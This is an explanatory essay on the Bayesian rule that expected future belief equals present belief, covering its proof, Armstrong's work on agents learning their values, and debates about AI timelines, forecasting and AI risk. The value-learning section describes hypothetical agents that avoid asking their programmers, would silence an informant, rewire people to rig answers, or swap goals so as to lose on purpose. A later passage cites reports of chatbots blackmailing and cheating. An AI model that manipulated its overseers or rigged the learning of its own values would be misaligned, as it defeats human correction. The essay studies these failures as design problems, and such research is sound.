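If the expected posterior always equals the prior, it is not obvious why anyone who only wants to know the truth should gather evidence. The philosopher A. J. Ayer raised this puzzle, and the statistician I. J. Good solved it by showing that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. In *The Principle of Predicted Improvement* (2019), Ronny Fernandez wanted a solution that didn't mention decisions. Fernandez conjectured, and Mark Sellke proved, that the probability you give to whichever hypothesis is true should rise on average when you make a relevant observation.

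The chemist in the first worked example, for instance, has a prior of 0.9. Before the experiment, the chemist gives the truth a probability of 0.9 if the theory is right and 0.1 if it is wrong, so the expected value is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. After the experiment, the expected value is about 0.858.

| | Chance of this case | Average change in belief in the theory | Average change in belief in the truth |
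|---|---|---|---|
| Theory right | 0.9 | 0.900 to 0.921 | 0.900 to 0.921 |
| Theory wrong | 0.1 | 0.900 to 0.709 | 0.100 to 0.291 |
| Weighted average | | 0.900 to 0.900 | 0.820 to 0.858 |

The third column shows conservation of expected evidence. Belief in the theory tends to rise if the theory is right and fall if it is wrong, and the two cancel. In the fourth column, the fall in the second row counts as a gain, because believing a wrong theory less means believing the truth more. The chemist can't expect the experiment to raise or lower belief in the theory on average, but can say that it will probably bring that belief closer to the truth. It may still do harm, because if the theory is correct, the chemist's belief in it has a 5 percent chance of dropping to 0.474.

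Sellke's short proof compares what each hypothesis contributes to the expected score before and after the observation. The contribution is the square of the prior beforehand and the average of the squared posterior afterwards. The average of the squares of a set of numbers is never smaller than the square of their average, and by conservation of expected evidence the average posterior is the prior. So the expected score rises unless the observation has nothing to do with the hypotheses, in which case it stays the same. Fernandez's principle follows from the rule it seems to contradict. Several commenters found this hard to see at first, because H stands for one particular hypothesis in the old equation and for whichever hypothesis is true in the new one.

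### Agents that learn what to value

Yudkowsky's rule keeps inquirers from steering their own beliefs, as long as the facts don't depend on what they do. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what happens when an artificial agent is learning its *values*, for instance by asking people. He first raised the question in *Cake, or death!* (2012), named after an Eddie Izzard sketch.

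The agent assigns equal probability to two utility functions, rules that give each outcome a score. One gives a point for every cake the agent hands out, and the other gives a point for every death it causes. The agent can produce one cake or three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which function is right without losing any points. In the naive version, it scores its future with its present, mixed values, so each cake or death is worth half a point. Causing three deaths without asking scores 1.5. Asking is equally likely to lead to one cake, worth 0.5, or three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1, so the agent doesn't ask.

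The remedy is to score each outcome by the values that would be correct in that case. Asking is now worth 1 or 3, an average of 2, and the agent asks. But suppose the agent works out beforehand that the programmer will say "cake". Asking now leads to a single cake, worth 1, while not asking leaves its values mixed and leads to three deaths, worth 1.5. The agent avoids the question, because hearing the answer would change its values but predicting it does not. To rule this out, Armstrong proposed "conservation of expected correctness", which requires that, for every action, the expected probability that a given utility function is correct must equal the present probability.

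Some readers objected that the agent was Bayesian and so must already obey the rule. Armstrong replied in *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified* (2014) with the example of a child who wants a cookie. The child strongly suspects that its parents would forbid it, so it takes one without asking. This is rational if the child assigns a value of 1 to stealing without having been told not to, −1 to stealing after being told, and 0 to leaving the cookie alone. The rule does not cover facts that depend on one's own decisions, an exception already found in 2007 by the commenter who confirmed a theory by posting. The wrongness of stealing is such a fact for the child, because asking creates it. The rule would hold automatically if morality were a fixed, objective fact, but otherwise the designer has to build it in.

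Building it in turned out to be difficult. In *Value learning: ultra-sophisticated Cake or Death*, also from 2014, Armstrong first rewrote the condition to compare any two actions, because doing nothing is an action too. He then described a case that the condition fails to rule out. An agent gets one attempt at making a cake or a death. The easy task always succeeds and the hard one succeeds only a tenth of the time, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It expects a score of 0.275 from picking at random. It then overhears a trusted person say that the right task is the hard one. Cake and death are still equally likely to be right, so the condition is satisfied, but the agent can no longer expect more than 0.1 and would rather have silenced the speaker.

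A commenter objected that an ordinary agent does not kill the messenger who brings bad news about its prospects. Armstrong answered that an agent still loading its values doesn't maximise a single fixed utility function, and that no conservation law covers statements that combine values with independent facts "unless we put it there by hand". The proposed repair was to extend the condition to these statements. Armstrong suspected that this was enough, but noted having thought the same about the earlier condition.

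Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, described when agents have a reason to manipulate the choice of their values, and gave a design for an "indifferent" agent that has none. Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, found a more basic gap, which is that an agent can conserve the average answer while wrecking the source of the information. The agent could build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, or one that predicts what people will say and rewires them to say the opposite. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, they remain equally likely in either case.

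Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned these puzzles into definitions. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts so as to collect as much reward as it can. Here it learns the reward function, the rule that hands out the reward, while it is already acting on it. A policy is the agent's plan for choosing actions, and a history is the sequence of its actions and observations. For each complete history h, let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by the probability that the learning process gives to each after h. The process is *unriggable* if, from any partial history g, the sum over all complete histories

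Σ P(h | g, policy) · e(h)

is the same for every policy. Whatever the agent does, it can't push the reward function it expects to end up with in any direction. These expected reward functions form a martingale, as ordinary Bayesian beliefs do.

The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because choosing a parent means choosing a career. If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the odds are even whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, because in a world where the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the answer. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is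 *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the reward function depends only on facts about the world.

Riggable learning can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career is right. A child who knows what both parents will say still asks her, because scoring 9 as a banker is better than scoring 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never does this, but such an agent can still misbehave as the rewiring robots did. In their chess example, a coin toss decides which colour the agent plays, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, it may swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win. Swapping leaves the probability of each goal at one half, but the agent does it because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

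They also trained simple agents in a small grid, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and a parent at either end. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the first answer it gets. The "counterfactual" agent aims for whatever the mother would have said if the agent had followed a fixed route to her, and the table gives both agents' scores measured against that answer.

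| What the agent expects | What the standard agent does | Its average reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

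The second row repeats the Cake or Death problem. The agent can predict the answer and avoids hearing it, and it earns 4.9 by its own calculation. In the first row, it wastes four steps collecting an answer it already knows.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone *will* write in an envelope in an hour can write its own. If it is told instead to maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. However, the designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". By the same analysis, a process that lets people correct it while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

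## 2021 to 2026: the rule in arguments about AI progress and risk

In his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky made a claim that seemed to break his own rule. The essay argues against attempts to predict from biology when people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Its main target was a 2020 report from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The report estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network comparable to a human brain, and when that much would become affordable. Its median date was 2050.

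The essay is a dialogue. One character says that an unknown error is equally likely to make such an estimate too high or too low, so the risk of error should widen the range without moving its centre. Yudkowsky disagrees, because "knowledge is a ratchet that usually only turns one way". Researchers keep finding methods that need less computation, so an estimate that assumes today's methods will predictably turn out too high. He adds that anyone who learned in detail how brains and AIs use computation would see that the comparison is useless, and that people who don't know the details should be able to foresee this. In other cases, he realised afterwards that almost any specific fact would have moved him in the same direction.

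The 2007 post says that nobody can expect, on average, to end up more confident than they are now. A LessWrong post from March 2022, *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"*, resolves the conflict between this rule and the claim quoted in its title by reading the claim as a description of people whose prior is wrong. If nearly everything they could learn would raise their confidence, the average of their possible posteriors is higher than their prior, and they should raise the prior now. A commenter gave the example of project planning. People schedule projects as if nothing will go wrong, but if asked, they would say that something probably will, and any setback would lengthen the project. With invented numbers, someone who expects a project to take 10 weeks without a setback and 14 with one, and who thinks a setback is 80 percent likely, should already be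 planning for 13.2 weeks.

Another commenter's remark shows that the word "nearly" leaves a gap in the argument. In Demski's example of the universal law, the prior was correct even though the test was almost certain to raise confidence. People who expect most facts to push them one way still have to ask how far the exceptions would push them back. The 2022 post's writer had no realistic example and wasn't sure that Yudkowsky's would convince everyone, since brains and AIs might turn out to be similar where it matters.

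In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy's character answers that the model already assumes the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years. If so, the estimate already includes some foreseeable progress, and the disagreement is about how much more to expect. Yudkowsky replied that researchers would switch to different approaches instead of speeding up the one in the report. Forecasts have since moved in the direction he expected. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and current estimates mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But the retrospective credits the report with predicting the AI boom, and says the assumptions its contemporaries challenged have mostly held up.

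### Whether a good forecast should drift

Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly on Facebook that a slightly better Bayesian spends a lifetime watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions". The better Bayesian, he said, made the same change six years earlier in order to be free for "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect". He also wondered whether Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, would do better to predict what its own forecast will be in three years.

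Gregory Lewis, in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, defended the forecasters. Many of their questions have a deadline, such as whether a head of state will die before a certain date. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this is 1 percent in any month and the deadline is a year away. The forecast should start at 11.4 percent. After a month, there is a 99 percent chance that it will have fallen to 10.5 percent and a 1 percent chance that it will have risen to 100 percent. The probability-weighted average is still 11.4 percent. A forecaster who goes straight to zero because the forecast will probably fall is overconfident.

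Lewis thinks that forecasts without this kind of deadline effect tend to drift too. In January 2022 Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron a 60 percent chance of re-election as French president. Someone who agreed should have expected the next piece of news to favour Macron, since they thought he would probably win. In Lewis's illustration, good news raises the forecast to 63 percent and bad news lowers it to 54. For these to average 60, good news must be twice as likely as bad. Someone who knew everything would forecast either 0 or 100 percent, with a 60 percent chance of it being 100, and Lewis argues that a small step towards knowing everything should also be more likely to raise the forecast than to lower it.

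The lean can be slight, though. Suppose a poll points to the eventual winner 55 percent of the time, whoever that is. It has a 51 percent chance of favouring Macron, which would raise the forecast to 64.7 percent, and a 49 percent chance of lowering it to 55.1. At least at first, someone who updates on a series of such polls will look much like Yudkowsky's random walker. Even a fair random walk that starts at 60 has a 60 percent chance of reaching 100 before it reaches 0.

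A steady drift can also come from updating too slowly, which was Yudkowsky's complaint. To tell the difference, Lewis would check a forecaster's record over many questions. If events they rated at 80 percent happen about 80 percent of the time, both early and late in the life of a question, the drift isn't a mistake. It also doesn't prove much if the crowd keeps moving towards your forecast. Suppose the crowd correctly gives each of ten events a 90 percent chance and you give each 99 percent. Nine happen, so the crowd moves your way nine times out of ten. But you do worse on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, with 0.196 against the crowd's 0.180.

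The 2023 LessWrong post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* applied the same reasoning to people who become slightly more worried about AI every year. Suppose they believe that AI will destroy humanity unless someone finds a way to make it safe, and that someone could find one at any time. Each year without a solution should make them a little more pessimistic, and a convincing solution would make them much less so. It would be a mistake to tell them to become as pessimistic now as the trend suggests they will eventually be. That advice would be good for someone who relied on one specific obstacle to dangerous AI and then saw the obstacle disappear.

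One commenter doubted that this describes many real people, since few of those with steadily rising estimates seem to follow AI safety research when they update. Another pointed out that a trend can come from counting the same evidence repeatedly. If you hear several people in turn announce a new belief, and they all rely on the same technical result, you may already have updated too far, in which case the right correction is to move back toward your earlier estimate.

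### Carlsmith and the fear of machines not yet built

"Predictable updating about AI risk" (2023), by Joe Carlsmith, is the fullest application of the rule to AI. Carlsmith, who worked on AI risk for Open Philanthropy, had noticed that each time a company released a better AI, many people became more worried about "doom", an existential catastrophe caused by AI whose goals conflict with ours. This makes sense if the AI's abilities surprised them. But people who already expect AI to improve a lot should not need to see it happen before worrying more.

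He asks readers to imagine being 80 percent sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the probability of doom at 50 percent, and if not, at 10 percent. Their probability now should be

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

But GPT-6 is far away and abstract, so they may guess that a scary smart GPT-6 would raise their probability to only 20 percent. That gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 18 percent. When it arrives and is scary smart, they jump to 50 percent. Someone could exploit this by getting them to agree now that, if GPT-6 is scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. They now expect the ticket to be worth $20 in that case, but they will then think it is worth $50.

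GPT-5 and GPT-6 were both hypothetical when Carlsmith wrote, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 in 2026. Anyone who wrote down such numbers in 2023 can now compare them with their current views. A mismatch doesn't prove that they made a mistake, because they may have received other evidence since. Carlsmith also notes that the 50 percent is an average, so the actual machine could be more or less alarming than a typical scary smart one.

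The rule also limits the chance anyone can assign to becoming much more worried. The chance that a probability will ever grow to x times its present value is at most 1/x. Suppose the probability is now p and has a chance q of ever reaching xp. If we record its value when it first reaches xp, or at the end if it never does, the expected recorded value must equal p. That expected value is also at least q times xp, so q is at most 1/x. The chance of the probability ever doubling is therefore at most 50 percent, and the chance of it ever growing tenfold is at most 10 percent.

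This matters most for very small probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad had put the probability of doom at 0.00002 percent, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate must think there is less than a one in fifty thousand chance that it will ever rise to 1 percent. If they also think GPT-6 is more likely than not to be as impressive as it turns out to be, seeing its abilities can't alone raise their estimate above 0.00004 percent. Likewise, someone who is 99.99 percent sure of doom must think there is at most a 1 percent chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99 percent. Thorstad himself thinks we may not be able to estimate this risk sensibly at all, and Carlsmith suspects that this is the more important disagreement.

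Another example in the essay is a sceptic who keeps the probability of doom below 0.1 percent because no leading journal has published the argument for it. If there is a 10 percent chance that one will, and publication would raise the sceptic's estimate to 1 percent, the estimate should already be at least 0.1 percent.

Carlsmith found the same kind of mistake in his own work. In a 2021 report he put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5 percent, and the probability that advanced AI systems able to act on their own would exist by then at 65 percent. Together these imply a risk of about 8 percent if such systems are built. But he expected to be much more frightened than that when facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion. He soon more than doubled his 5 percent estimate. By the 1/x limit, he should have given such an increase less than a 50 percent chance beforehand,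 but he decided that the old number had probably been wrong and that it was best to say "oops".

He also describes a case, suggested by the researcher Katja Grace, in which people should expect to become more worried about something they think is unlikely. You are in a boat on a river, and there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will tell you so. One in ten waterfalls is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8 percent. There is an 80 percent chance that you will pass the first mile without seeing a sign, in which case your estimate will rise to 10 percent. This exception to the general tendency Lewis describes depends on your being unable to hear from a distance how big the waterfall is. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe may be in the same position. But the likely rise is only from 8 to 10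 percent. A passenger who sees no sign and jumps to 50 percent either has other, surprising evidence or had the wrong estimate before.

One objection is that the later fear may be irrational. People with a phobia of flying know they will overestimate the chance of a crash once they are on the plane, but they should not raise their estimate in advance. As with the drunken guest, the rule only covers future beliefs that a person has reason to trust. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because that self will have seen more, but he calls this a judgement call. He accepts that if his future self finds AGI less frightening than expected, that counts too. Without naming Yudkowsky, he also objects to the line about "sane people with self-respect", because it leaves out "in expectation" and could persuade readers that every predictable update is a fault.

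### How much a belief should move in total

The rule also limits how much people should expect to change their minds over time. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measured the uncertainty of a belief p as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50 percent and zero at certainty. They measured movement as the sum of the squared changes in the belief. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. When a belief changes from p to p′, the expected value of p′ is p, so both quantities equal the expected value of p′², minus p².

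Their example is a person who watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads.

| Tosses | Belief in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75. Someone who keeps swinging between 30 and 70 percent without getting closer to an answer is probably overreacting. Someone who climbs from 50 to 95 percent in forty-five one-point steps has a total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, of only 0.0045, while their uncertainty has fallen by about 0.2. A forecaster who does this on all kinds of questions is probably updating too slowly, but one such climb doesn't prove it, since questions with deadlines produce climbs like this.

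Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters moved 20 percent more than their gains in certainty justified. This suggests that forecasters in general are more likely to overreact than to update too slowly, the fault Yudkowsky mocked. The result doesn't settle the question for AI, partly because other tests are better at detecting a drift towards one particular answer.

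In 2024 Thomas Kwa used similar mathematics in a LessWrong post, *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. If a belief starts at 50 percent and moves one point at a time until it reaches 0 or 100, the squared changes should add up to 0.25 on average. Each step contributes 0.0001, so this takes an average of 2,500 steps, or four or five a week if the evidence arrives evenly over ten years. A commenter whose probability of doom often moved by five points within a few weeks calculated the same way that about ten such moves a year would be right, and concluded that they were updating too much.

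A commenter, Lawrence, objected that the result depends heavily on the size of the steps. If they are ten points each, there should be only 25 of them. If there is no evidence until an AI either takes over or doesn't, the belief will slip by about a tenth of a point in a typical week, with at most one large jump. Other commenters also expected the evidence to come in bursts. Kwa replied that share prices move in bursts too, yet 1 percent weekly changes are common. He and Lawrence then agreed on a joint statement, in which they accepted that some models imply a 1 percent update in most weeks and others don't. They advised against trying to make such updates, because thinking about the question is better than counting how often one's answer changes.

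### Evidence that counts only towards alarm

Carlsmith recalls overhearing a conversation in 2018 about whether AI systems might develop hidden goals during training. One person who was worried about this remarked offhand that they would let experimental results increase their concern, but only theoretical arguments reduce it. This policy breaks the rule because if finding hidden goals in an experiment would raise the probability of danger, not finding them must lower it, though perhaps only slightly.

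Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made a similar charge against Yudkowsky without mentioning his rule. The three, who founded the AI company Mechanize, were replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods give AIs alien preferences that would lead a superhuman AI to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues complain that whatever happens, the pair say their theories were "always compatible with the new evidence". Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of chatbots blackmailing people, cheating and praising Hitler as support, but dismiss friendly behaviour as weak evidence because companies train for it.

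The rule allows a claim that evidence is merely compatible with a hypothesis, and it allows a bad result to count for more than a good one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI behaves well in 99.9 percent of tests if its preferences are benign and in 99 percent if they are alien. Starting from even odds, one bad result raises the probability of alien preferences to 91 percent, while one good result lowers it only to 49.8 percent. 500 independent good results would lower it to about 1 percent, but conversations with the same model are far from independent, so the real effect would be much smaller. Yudkowsky and Soares would break the rule only if they gave good behaviour no weight. Barnett and colleagues also dispute the likelihoods, since they think the bad behaviour on the list is typical of humans and therefore not a sign of alien preferences.

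The replies concentrated on what the theory predicts. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, answered that no existing AI could survive on its own or take over, so none would gain anything by trying. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that the dangerous behaviour might not appear until AIs are very capable. If that is right, the absence of plots so far is about equally likely whether or not the theory is true, so it is very weak evidence. A theory like this can follow the rule and still rest mostly on its prior, as Warren's did. Barnett and colleagues argue against the prior with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be a plot to poison everyone, they say, but nobody should take that seriously without specific evidence.

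*Reasons to believe current AI models are conscious*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, invokes conservation of expected evidence to argue that the lack of evidence that AI models are *not* conscious is evidence that they are. In the next sentence, the writer admits to having no good idea what such evidence would look like. This undermines the argument, because a lack of evidence against a claim supports it only to the extent that we would expect to find such evidence if the claim were false, and nobody can judge that without knowing what to look for.

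The post's next point does better because it names something that would count against consciousness, a lack of introspection. Researchers have found that when they tell a model to think about elephants while it writes something unrelated, its internal representation of elephants becomes strongly active. A commenter thought that a lack of introspection might be evidence against consciousness, but that finding introspection was roughly neutral. If not finding introspection lowers the probability of consciousness, finding it must raise that probability. But "roughly neutral" can still be right if models would probably have introspection whether or not they were conscious. If, to use invented figures, 99 percent of conscious models and 90 percent of unconscious ones had introspection, and the odds of consciousness started out even, finding introspection would raise the probability of consciousness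 only from 50 to 52 percent, whereas not finding it would lower the probability to 9 percent.
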